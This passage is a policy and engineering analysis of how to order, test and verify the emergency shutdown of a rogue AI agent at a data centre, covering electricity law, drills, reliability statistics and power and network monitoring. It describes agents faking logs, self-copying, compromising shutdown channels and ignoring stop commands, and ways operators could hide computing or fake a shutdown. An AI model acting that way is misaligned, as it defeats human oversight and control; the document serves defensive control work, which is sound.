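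Officials would cut the electricity only if the other steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues think those steps could fail for four reasons: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. They also warn against treating these as independent, because a capable system might cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise shut it down.

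In the main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't intervene because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

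The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system, because in a civilisational emergency officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles. It also accepts that a power cut probably won't work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

This scenario seems to support a duty on data centre operators more than a new power over utilities. The operator of the colocation building could open the breakers to the firm's racks within minutes and leave its other tenants alone. A grid cut would push every tenant onto backup power, and the agent would keep running. The operator might refuse, and Colgan and colleagues point out that a court order to compel it would take time. A law requiring operators to obey a shutdown order immediately would address that delay.

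The paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the agent could be very hard because inference sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough to contain a rogue AI agent. Grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself to another location.

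Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act might let the Department of Energy order a facility's electricity cut, but it doesn't clearly cover this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes the section as giving the department discretion to require "almost any change" to the electricity system temporarily. But the section refers to connecting facilities and to generating, delivering, exchanging and transmitting electricity, and the emergencies it names are mostly shortages. A government lawyer could argue that authority over delivery includes authority to stop it, but with no precedent for using the section against an AI system, officials couldn't count on winning that argument quickly.

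The department has recently used section 202(c) to let PJM move data centres onto the backup supplies that would keep them running through a power cut. Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports that Wright signed an order in January allowing PJM to make data centres switch to their generators during a cold snap. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* describes a similar order, issued on May 18, as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts. PJM told sites in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but according to Spotlight PA (2026) it had not yet required any to switch.

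### What Texas already requires

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, makes large electricity users prepare for disconnection. Inside Climate News reports that part of it became known as a "kill switch". The purpose is to protect the grid. During a winter storm in 2021, millions of Texan households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept power.

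The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three arrangements with different thresholds and notice periods. Under one, a new or expanded site that would draw more than 75 megawatts has to disclose any backup generation that can supply at least half of its demand. In a grid emergency, after using nearly all the services it can buy on the market, the grid operator ERCOT may have the utility order such a site to run its generators or reduce its load. ERCOT must set a threshold at which it may give "reasonable notice" of a possible order, but the law doesn't require it to give notice or specify a number of hours.

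Another provision requires a utility, before it connects a customer at transmission voltage, to have a protocol for curtailing that customer when the grid operator is imposing blackouts, and any equipment the protocol needs. This applies to sites connected after December 31, 2025, except for certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The provision itself has no 75-megawatt threshold, although the chairman of the state's utility commission preferred to use that figure while the rules were being worked out.

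The law also creates a paid service in which sites of at least 75 megawatts offer to cut their demand after 24 hours' notice. Industry had lobbied for a day's warning before any disconnection, but the final text guarantees it only for cuts made under the paid service. Slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) also list the notice under that service.

The law is in force, but the commission has been writing the detailed rules in stages. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the commission adopted rules for connecting large sites that were softer than its first draft. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power.

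Senate Bill 6 is good evidence that a state can make cut-off equipment a condition of connecting to the grid. The law doesn't seem to have driven companies away. Maria Faconti, a lawyer whose clients work in the energy industry, told Inside Climate News that it hadn't slowed development in Texas.

The law is much weaker evidence that a state could stop an AI system. If ERCOT ordered the invented site to run its generators, the site would comply by no longer drawing 125 megawatts from the grid, but all 480 replicas would keep running. The law applies only when electricity is short, so ERCOT couldn't use it to respond to something a model had done. Its 75-megawatt threshold would also miss small inference sites. The disclosure rule has a gap too, because it wouldn't cover backup that could supply only 49% of the invented site's demand, even though that backup could still run 392 racks.

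Utility Dive reports that in a case about large electricity users beside a wind project, the commission refused to let a second load stay online while the first was curtailed, because that would undermine the aim of freeing generating capacity for the grid in an emergency. An AI shutdown mandate would need a similar rule, since an operator told to stop one group of racks could otherwise keep the same model running on another.

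Other grid authorities may be slow to follow Texas. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during grid shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

### The damage from an abrupt cut

Fortune (2026) reports that rapid swings in AI computing are already damaging data centres' equipment. A single ordered cut stresses equipment differently from repeated swings, so this is only a rough guide to its effects. The order in which the equipment stops probably matters more. If the coolant pumps lost power while batteries kept a 125-kilowatt rack running, the chips would heat up very quickly. Their built-in protection should switch them off, but an operator shouldn't rely on it. It is safer to cut power to the racks first and leave the cooling on for a while.

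An abrupt cut also erases whatever is in the machines' working memory, including an agent's unfinished tasks and any messages it hasn't yet stored. Investigators might need these to understand what the agent was doing. The cut may also corrupt files that a server was writing. The five minutes that the invented operator set aside for saving evidence would prevent much of this loss, but staff would have to skip that step if the model was doing serious harm.

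Cutting the power could harm other tenants more than the company that received the order. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, raised this concern about Senate Bill 6, noting that some sites support health care, emergency services and banking. A mandate could reduce the danger by requiring separate circuits for each large tenant.

A sudden cut can also disturb the grid. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, so when a large load disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, protective devices disconnect more equipment and the disturbance can spread.

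In the July 2026 event, demand fell by about 3.1 gigawatts in roughly 30 seconds, according to Dmytro Sizov's 2026 Ukrainian-language summary of a TechCrunch report. The surplus reached 3.49 gigawatts, and the grid took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but nobody lost power. The data centres had accounted for only about 3% of demand on the PJM grid.

The grid could probably withstand the loss of a single site. Shannon Miller, the founder of a company that builds local power systems, told Fortune that half the demand of a one-gigawatt data centre can come and go every few seconds. Shutting down every site that runs a popular model would be riskier. Cutting off five sites with Abilene's computing load would remove more than four gigawatts of demand at once, more than PJM lost in July. If officials did this by opening grid breakers, the grid would suddenly lose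 the full load while the computing continued on backup power.

Facility operators can reduce the disturbance to the grid by ending jobs before they cut the power and by warning the grid operator. A one-gigawatt site that reduced its demand by 100 megawatts a minute would reach zero in ten minutes, within a 15-minute limit.

Regulators are pushing data centres to stay on the grid during brief disturbances. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) expects mandatory rules of this kind, known as "ride-through" rules, to spread quickly. PJM is considering them, and Texas adopted its own by unanimous vote on July 9, 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A shutdown mandate should state that an ordered disconnection doesn't breach these rules, so that an operator with minutes to act doesn't need legal advice on which duty comes first.

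## Testing the shutdown before an emergency

An operator could install every switch, script and relay described so far and still find in an emergency that one of them doesn't work. This happened to OpenAI on September 20, 2026, as Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). A training run should have stopped automatically when an agent in it reached the internet, but it kept going. A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but staff didn't end the run by hand until about two and a half hours after the alert. By then OpenAI had adopted its 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts, which Axios had reported ten days earlier.

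According to Johnson, California's expert panel recommended in November that developers of large AI systems demonstrate they can shut down their models in an emergency. A future law would have to specify which tests count, because "demonstrate" could mean anything from handing over a document to stopping a whole site without warning.

### Why idle equipment fails unnoticed

A shutdown mechanism may go unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency. Chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency valves, so their engineers run periodic tests, called proof tests, to reveal hidden faults.

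HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives an approximation for the chance that an idle safety system will fail when someone needs it:

average probability of failure on demand = rate of hidden faults × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any point between tests. Suppose a shutdown mechanism develops an average of 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years. Just after a successful test, the chance that it is broken is zero. With annual tests, that chance rises to about 2% before the next test and averages about 1% over the year. If the operator tests only every five years, the chance rises to about 10% before each test and averages about 5%, so the mechanism is about five times as likely to fail in an emergency as it would be with annual tests.

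The approximation works only when the probabilities are small, each test finds every fault, and repairs are quick. Emergencies must also be much rarer than tests, or an emergency will probably expose the fault before a test does. AI companies may not meet that last condition. OpenAI needed to stop its own agents in July 2026 and again in September, so a yearly test could easily have come too late.

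Operators may come to see the tests as a waste of time because nearly all of them pass. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a component that develops two hidden faults per million hours. Yearly tests would take about 56 years to find a fault in that component, but in a plant with 25 such components, they should find one about every second year.

The formula suits breakers, relays and batteries better than it suits software. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* argues that software which acts only on demand has the same probability of failure on each demand, however long it has been waiting. Since a shutdown script doesn't wear out, it fails either because it contained a mistake from the start or because someone later added racks, updated the scheduler or changed a password. An operator should therefore repeat the tests after every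 significant change as well as at fixed intervals.

### Seven tests, from the cheapest to the most disruptive

The cheapest test is a document review, in which an inspector compares the shutdown procedure with the current rack list, staff rota and wiring diagrams. At the invented site from earlier sections, a careful reader would have noticed that the shutdown script missed the 280 training racks. A pass shows that the operator has a complete plan on paper, but not that the script runs or that staff will answer the phone.

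In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an imaginary one. This is a good way to discover disagreements about authority, such as whether the engineer on duty may stop a service with paying customers. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future. The players took a few months of game time to shut down a rogue AI worldwide by unplugging the servers, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The delay depended on the participants' assumptions, so it's weak evidence about how long a real shutdown would take.

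Passing a tabletop exercise shows that the participants know their roles and agree on who makes decisions. It doesn't test the equipment, because a participant can say "we disable failover" whether or not the command works.

To test the command path, the regulator sends a drill order through the real channel, and staff carry out every step except the final command. A drill at 2:00 on a Saturday morning would have revealed that the hypothetical developer's only contact was asleep. A pass shows that an order reaches someone who can act on it in time, but not that the final command will stop any computing. Because the drill doesn't interrupt computing, the operator can repeat it often.

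The operator can also test components individually by ending one replica, blocking one network connection or opening the breakers to one rack. Passing these tests shows that each component works by itself, but not that the components work together or at a larger scale. For example, a scheduler that ends one replica promptly may fall behind when it has to end hundreds.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops their output if the system itself goes down. Component tests could check both claims. An inspector could choose running jobs at random and time how long each takes to stop, then have staff disconnect a small group of machines from Control Room and see whether their output stops. These tests wouldn't measure how long staff take to reach a decision. They also wouldn't cover the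 models that serve OpenAI's customers, because Control Room handles research workloads.

In a partial live stop, the operator shuts down a substantial share of the cluster's real work, for example 48 of the 480 replicas, for an hour. A pass shows that the chosen replicas stop on time, that failover software doesn't restart them and that other customers' racks keep running. It doesn't show whether the method would work on all 480. The developer can't test its training run this way, because the run halts if even a fraction of its chips stop.

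A full shutdown test of all 760 racks directly measures how long the shutdown takes and whether it is complete. It also shows whether the developer can start everything again, which matters because officials may hesitate to order a shutdown that could do lasting damage. But passing an announced test shows only that the shutdown works when staff have prepared for it. The test also can't reveal a copy of the model at another site.

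Staff can't prepare for an unannounced test shutdown. Only a few people know the date, including the inspector, a senior manager and the grid operator, which has to be ready for demand to drop suddenly by 95 megawatts. Passing the test is the best available evidence that the site could obey a shutdown order on an ordinary day. It doesn't show that the shutdown would work during a cyberattack or against a model that resists.

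Models have interfered with shutdown instructions in experiments, and Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ignored repeated commands to stop deleting a Meta safety researcher's emails. Shutdown tests therefore must not rely on the model's cooperation and should end the model's programs from outside.

A regulator probably can't run the most demanding tests at every site, but it can run simpler tests on all operators and demanding ones on a sample. The European Central Bank did this in a cyber resilience test of the banks it supervises from January to July 2024 (ECB, 2024). The scenario was a cyberattack that had got past every defence and badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors chose 28 of them to actually recover their IT systems, provide evidence that the recovery had worked and host a supervisory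 visit.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that the test led the sector to raise cybersecurity spending by an average of 45%, with the largest increases at banks that had previously underinvested. This suggests that a supervised test can prompt operators to act even when most of them only have to submit documents, but it doesn't prove that the banks can now recover faster.

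### Testing the order channel

The regular exercises in Sobel's clause would need to test whether staff can recognise a forged order, so a regulator would have to send false orders as well as genuine ones.

One approach is to send staff ten drill messages over several months without telling them which are genuine. Staff should accept the genuine orders and reject the following:

- an order with an invalid digital signature, or one signed by an official who has left the job;
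- an old order that someone has copied and sent again;
- a genuine order addressed to a different company or site;
- a phone call from someone who claims to be the minister and insists that there is no time for checks.

Staff can fail by obeying a forged order or by refusing a genuine one. Efforts to prevent one mistake tend to cause the other. If an operator punishes an engineer for obeying a forged order, the next engineer may spend 20 minutes checking a real one. The test should therefore record how long staff take to accept each genuine order. At the invented site, they have three minutes to do so.

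Drills also create a weakness. If the word "DRILL" in an email's subject line marks a drill, an attacker who can alter the email could add it to a real order, and staff would leave the model running. The digital signature should cover the drill label, so that any change to it invalidates the order. Staff should also practise with messages that look real until the last step, when the software reveals the drill and blocks the final command.

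The regulator should test whether a shutdown order still gets through when the usual channel is down. Officials could announce that email and the company's login system are unavailable, then try to send the order by satellite phone or courier. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the computer systems that would carry out a shutdown order, and might also falsify the monitoring data. To look for both weaknesses, hired security testers could start with the same access as the model and try to read, delay or alter an order, or to make a running replica look as if it had stopped.

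### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A shutdown usually consists of several steps that all have to work. Suppose there are five: checking the order, approving the shutdown, disabling failover, ending the jobs and keeping them off. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five work 0.99⁵ of the time, or about 95%. An operator could therefore report excellent results for every step and still fail to carry out about one order in 20. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain, engineers can estimate the combined failure rate by adding the individual rates, provided they are small.

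But faults often don't occur independently. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a safety system with three identical parts that works as long as any two of them do. If 10% of faults affect all three parts at once, those shared faults account for about 87% of the system's probability of failure. An AI operator might have three ways of stopping a model that all require staff to log in through the same service. Each would pass its own test, but if the login service failed, staff could use none of them. The operator can find this kind of fault by switching off the shared service during a drill.

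Backup mechanisms can also hide faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists redundant equipment among the reasons proof tests miss failures. At the invented site, the script might fail to end a replica, and the manual cut-off might stop the rack a few minutes later. An inspector who checked only whether the rack had stopped would record a pass and miss the broken script. The operator should test each method with the others switched off.

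HSE also gives an example of how much partial testing can achieve. An emergency valve develops 0.016 hidden faults a year, and the plant shuts down to test it fully only every four years. By the formula, the valve has a 3.2% chance of failing on demand. Engineers can also move the valve partway every three months while the plant is running. This reveals faults such as sticking, which make up 0.009 of the 0.016 faults a year, but it can't show whether the valve closes completely. The partial tests reduce the chance of failure to about 1.5%. Running them every hour would only reduce it to 1.4%, because only the full test reveals the remaining faults.

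The same calculation applies to a data centre. Suppose the hypothetical site's shutdown mechanism develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, and that a component test can find three-quarters of them. The rest appear only when everything stops at once.

| Testing schedule | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Full stop every five years, no component tests | 5% |
| Full stop every five years, monthly component tests | 1.3% |
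| Full stop every year, no component tests | 1% |
| Full stop every year, monthly component tests | 0.3% |

Monthly component tests improve the shutdown's reliability nearly as much as moving from a full stop every five years to one every year, and they cost much less. But once the operator is running them, only more frequent tests of the whole system can make the shutdown much more reliable.

Process plants use a similar mix. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* describes partial valve movements, tests that come as close to end-to-end as possible while the plant is running, and full tests when it is offline.

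### How many drills are enough

Even a long run of successful drills supports only a modest claim about reliability. Jose (2023) gives the standard formula for the number of passes an operator needs if there are no failures:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

R is the reliability the operator wants to claim, C is the confidence level, and ln is the natural logarithm. To claim with 95% confidence that a shutdown fails less than 5% of the time, the operator needs 59 passes in a row. A mechanism that worked exactly 95% of the time would have a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 drills. With 58 drills the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

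An operator that ran a full drill every three months would need almost 15 years to complete 59. If it passed all four drills in the first year, it could claim only that the shutdown works more than 47% of the time. A mechanism that failed one time in ten would have about a 66% chance of passing all four.

The calculation also assumes that every drill tests the same system under the same conditions. No AI site stays unchanged for 15 years, and a major update to the scheduler arguably resets the count to zero. The drills also have to represent real emergencies, and 59 passes on weekday afternoons are little evidence that a shutdown would work on a Saturday night.

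Successfully stopping 59 replicas in one afternoon would be good evidence that the command works on individual racks. But it would be only one test of the scheduler, the staff and the order channel, because all 59 stops would depend on them in the same way.

Testing each component separately is the practical way to collect a large number of results. To claim with 95% confidence that a step works at least 99% of the time, an operator needs 299 passes without a failure. Software that checks the signature on a shutdown order could complete that many tests in an hour. The staff who approve the shutdown would need about six drills a week for a year, and by then they might have stopped taking the drills seriously. Full shutdowns will always be too rare to prove high reliability statistically, but they are worth running because a single one can reveal a mistake in how the steps fit together, such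 as a script that blocks new jobs on the wrong group of racks.

### How a test can mislead

The best figures on misleading tests come from the electricity industry. The grid operator PJM pays firms to arrange for their customers to cut electricity use on demand. Like an AI shutdown plan, these arrangements may go unused for years. If a firm's customers have not had to respond to a real emergency during the year, the firm must run a test and pay a penalty if they fall short.

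PJM's *Load Management Performance Report* (2023) compares the results for 13 years, six of which had both tests and real events. A score of 100% means the firms delivered exactly the reduction they had promised.

| Year | Score in tests | Score in real events | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 | 111% | 100% | 11 |
| 2011/12 | 107% | 91% | 16 |
| 2012/13 | 116% | 104% | 12 |
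| 2013/14 | 129% | 94% | 35 |
| 2019/20 | 150% | 78% | 72 |
| 2022/23 | 410% | 125% | 285 |

The test score was higher every time. The comparison is imperfect because customers who had responded to a real event didn't have to take the test, and in 2022/23 the test covered only about 5.5% of the promised reduction. But PJM attributes most of the historical gap to the difference between what the tests required and what a real event requires.

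The firms started each test themselves, on a working day of their choice, so their customers could prepare. They could also run as many tests as they liked and submit only one result. If an AI operator had the same freedom, a shutdown that worked only half the time would have a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An operator should have to report every test it starts, including those it abandons.

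PJM's scoring also gave credit to customers who were already using little electricity. During a winter storm on December 23, 2022, the firms scored 119%, but their customers cut use by an average of only 945 of the 4,376 megawatts the firms had told PJM to expect. The next day the firms scored 130%, but their customers cut only 2,158 of an expected 7,323 megawatts. Many factories and offices were probably already quiet just before Christmas, so they met their targets without switching much off. Utility Dive reports that PJM concluded from the storm that it needed better rules for estimating how much customers could cut.

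An AI operator could benefit from idle machines in the same way. If the training run had crashed that morning, or the operator had moved most users to another site before the drill, the racks would be easy to stop and the test would prove little. An inspector should record what is running just before the drill and count only the jobs that were active.

PJM introduced new testing rules in 2023 to address the gap between tests and real events. Even so, S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025) reports that customers delivered only 67% of what they had promised in the real events of summer 2025, compared with more than 90% in the past. A PJM manager said the reason was unclear. Regulators should probably expect a real shutdown to go worse than the drills, even after improving the drills.

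A friendly operator can also make a test too easy without cheating. Its engineers may choose the simplest scenario, put the best people on duty or quietly correct a mistake halfway through. The inspector may be reluctant to object. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as quoted by Johnson. The rules on who watches and signs off a test therefore affect how reliable a pass is.

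Many companies will want to run the drill on a separate test system to avoid disturbing their customers. A small copy of the site is useful for finding mistakes in a script, but it may have eight racks instead of 760, no paying users and none of the improvised connections that engineers add to a live system over the years. It will probably also have different passwords and permissions, so a script that works there could still lack permission to stop a customer-facing replica on the live system. Only a live test would reveal that problem.

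Data centre operators already have some experience of causing failures on purpose. They commonly run their backup generators every month, and NFPA 110, an American standard for emergency power, specifies at least 30 minutes under load. Netflix developed Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off some of the company's servers during working hours, so that engineers build services that can survive the loss. These exercises show that operators can tolerate planned disruption to live systems. But they succeed when the computing continues, which is the opposite of a shutdown test's aim, so a site that does very well in them may be especially hard to shut down.

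### What a live test costs

The main costs of a live test are lost training progress and lost service. At the invented site, the developer uses 20,160 chips for training and 34,560 to serve its main model to users. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and each chip that serves users earns $4 an hour. The developer stops everything for one hour and needs another half hour to restart.

The training run saves its progress every hour, so an unexpected stop destroys half an hour of work on average. Including the hour's pause and the restart, the developer loses two hours of training, at a cost of about $81,000. The developer also loses about $207,000 in revenue because the main model is unavailable for an hour and a half. The total is $288,000, or roughly 0.02% of what the model would earn at the site in a year.

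This estimate leaves out staff time, refunds, customers lost to competitors, and harm to people who depend on the service. The hospitals in the earlier example would switch to an older model on separate racks, and the drill would be a good time to check that the switch works.

Smaller tests are much cheaper. The timetable below is one possibility, with costs on the same assumptions.

| Test | How often | Computing stopped | Direct cost of each test |
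|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Yearly and after major changes | None | Staff time |
| Tabletop exercise | Twice a year | None | Staff time |
| Command path | Monthly, at varied hours | None | Staff time |
| Single component | Monthly | One replica | About $430 |
| Part of the cluster | Every three months | 48 replicas | Up to $21,000 |
| Full stop | Yearly | All 760 racks | Up to $288,000 |
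| Unannounced full stop | Every three years, in place of the announced one | All 760 racks | About $288,000 |

Stopping 48 replicas may cost almost nothing if the other 432 have enough spare capacity to serve the users of the stopped replicas. Testing a full shutdown most needs a cheaper method.

Planned maintenance can provide an opportunity to test a full stop. Data centres sometimes have to switch off racks to update the chips' firmware or service the cooling system, and the developer loses that computing time anyway. If the developer runs the test at the start of the maintenance, it adds only the cost of stopping suddenly. Saving the training progress just before the drill would remove about $20,000 of that cost, although a real emergency might not allow time for it. For a full stop outside maintenance, choosing an hour when the service has 40% of its usual traffic would reduce the lost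 revenue from $207,000 to about $83,000.

These savings can bring back the problem of idle machines, because an operator normally moves its users elsewhere and lets jobs finish before maintenance, which would leave little for the drill to stop. The developer should instead begin maintenance with the emergency shutdown, while the replicas are still serving users and the training run is still going. Staff will know the maintenance dates in advance, but the inspector can keep some of the surprise by waiting until the morning of the maintenance to decide whether to order a normal or an emergency shutdown.

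## Checking that an ordered shutdown has happened

Suppose a regulator orders the invented site to stop all its computing, and at 14:12 the operator replies that it has done so. The AI Kill Switch Act would require such a confirmation and a government check on it. The operator could be honestly mistaken, as OpenAI's staff were when they reported on July 23 that they had shut down a whole family of models. The regulator should therefore look for evidence that would be different if some of the computing were still running.

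### Logs and test requests

The operator's logs usually arrive first, within minutes, but the operator could alter them because it controls the machines that keep them. A chip's readings of its own power use and temperature have the same weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator could make up these readings or replay old ones. To fake a shutdown, an operator could replay the readings from its last maintenance weekend.

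The regulator can make readings harder to fake with an unpredictable request. For example, it might pick a rack at random and tell the operator to run a harmless test program on it for 30 seconds. If the readings don't change, they aren't live. Passing this test proves little, though, because a more careful cheat could add the expected change to the false readings.

The regulator can also send requests to the model as a customer would. If the model answers, it is still running somewhere, but if the request is rejected, the operator may only have closed the gateway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a dishonest operator might recognise the tester from an internet address or the wording of a request, and that testing a public service can't reveal private uses of the model. The test can also raise false alarms. An operator that has moved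 its hospital customers to an older model will still be answering requests, so the regulator has to work out which model is replying.

### Two unexplained megawatts

An electricity meter owned by the utility or the regulator doesn't depend on the operator's software. After the order, the reading at the hypothetical site falls from 125 megawatts to 5. This 5 megawatts is the residual load, the power a site still draws after its operator says it has shut down. The operator attributes 3 megawatts to coolant pumps, ventilation and lighting, and the regulator's engineers agree, but nobody can explain the other 2.

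A fall to 5 megawatts is good evidence that most of the racks have no power, because even idle chips use a lot of electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 63 to 96 watts for an idle Nvidia A100, an older chip, which is roughly a sixth to a quarter of its 400-watt maximum. If the site's 57,600 newer chips each use 1.4 kilowatts at full load and a similar share of that when idle, they would draw 13 to 19 megawatts with all of them idle.

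Leaving chips idle would also give the operator somewhere to hide work. Kimpson and colleagues derive the largest amount of hidden computing that a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. For a machine with no declared work, their formula reduces to:

hidden share of capacity = uncertainty in idle power ÷ (energy per hidden operation × operations per second at full capacity)

Their figures for the A100 are an uncertainty of 41.2 watts, a minimum of 0.51 trillionths of a joule per hidden operation, and a full capacity of 312 trillion operations a second. Dividing the uncertainty by the energy per operation, and then by full capacity, gives about 0.26. In the worst case, a chip that the operator describes as idle could therefore be doing about a quarter of its rated work without the meter detecting it. This assumes that every condition favours the operator at once, which may not be achievable,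 but the possibility is a good reason to cut power to the racks as well as ending the jobs.

The unexplained 2 megawatts could power about 1,400 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. A working rack also needs power for its processors and network equipment, so in practice 2 megawatts would run 16 of the site's 125-kilowatt racks.

This hardly matters for training a new model. The developer was using 280 racks, and 16 would take 17.5 times as long, so a three-month run would last more than four years. The exception is fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model further. It needs far less computing, and 16 racks might be plenty for removing a model's safeguards.

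For inference, 2 megawatts is a lot of power, because each rack can hold a complete replica of the model. If each of the 16 replicas handled 100 conversations at once, they could run 1,600 agents. Even one replica might be enough to continue an attack, and its rack would use only 0.1% of the site's normal power. If the meter is accurate to 0.5% of its full range, its error could conceal five racks.

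The meter could also miss a second power supply. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Finding out what the electricity is for

The 2 megawatts might have an innocent explanation, such as batteries recharging or several thousand chips that staff left switched on. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of increasing severity. The regulator could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, then a temporary pause, and finally impose partial penalties. They had international agreements in mind, where each step might take weeks, whereas an operator under an emergency order might get ten minutes to explain.

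If a facility still draws 5 megawatts after an ordered shutdown and the operator can't explain why, the simplest next step is to open the breakers that feed the racks and leave the cooling on. If the reading falls to 3 megawatts, something in the racks was using the other 2. If it stays at 5, the electricity is going elsewhere, possibly to racks that aren't on the wiring diagram.

Coolant temperature can help show whether the racks are off. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and 2 megawatts would warm about 48 litres of water a second by 10°C. If the coolant leaves the racks no warmer than it entered, they are probably off. This check can also detect racks running on a hidden generator, which the power readings would miss. However, pipes and metal stay warm for a while after a shutdown, and the coolant measurement is too coarse to detect a single running rack.

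A second check is to look for patterns in the site's power draw. A training run pauses about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the method, by varying the work in each training step to an extreme degree. Training then went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way nearly doubled the computing needed, and sometimes more than tripled it.

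All the power data in that study came from a simulation, and no one has yet shown that the method works at a real site. A more basic limit is that inference doesn't have a steady rhythm. The method could help rule out a hidden training run within the 2 megawatts, but the regulator is more worried about replicas.

Sensors closer to the chips can detect both. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle state. From five seconds of current, their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. It was much worse at spotting small training updates mixed with inference until they added a rule to detect the brief power dip each update causes.

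In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe in a way that suits a shutdown better. The verifier records only the permitted work, and the software flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might cheat. In a test on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

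After a full shutdown, the only permitted states are idle and off, so hidden inference should stand out too. One of Kimpson's tests supports this. When the recordings of permitted work left out the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, the monitor flagged every instance of that stage.

The recordings used to set the alarm threshold are the method's weak point. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the threshold, as a cheating operator might. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training didn't expose the problem. A regulator would have to supervise the recording closely, well before any emergency. It would also need a probe for each of the 57,600 chips, or one for each rack if the method turns out to work at that level.

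### Network traffic

If the site's external connection carries little or no traffic, the site has almost certainly stopped serving the public. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check the traffic's content as well as its volume. Devices on every cable into the data centre would compute a hash of the data that passes, a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor could later demand any part of it, check that it matches the hash, and send it to a secure facility for examination.

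The auditor can check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far there is only a design.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that these devices would not directly prevent hidden computing, but the devices would make it hard to get the results out. But an AI agent doesn't need to send much. At 100 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, its output would use one part in 30 million of a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator of a closed site might send more than that in legitimate temperature readings. A shutdown order should therefore list the few kinds of message that may still leave the site.

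### Signed hardware reports

A chip's signed report, or attestation, works well for proving that the chip is running an approved program. A fresh random number in each request prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Proving that a chip is running nothing is harder, because a chip without power can't sign anything. If 1,152 chips fail to answer, they may be off, or the operator may have disconnected them from the regulator and kept them working.

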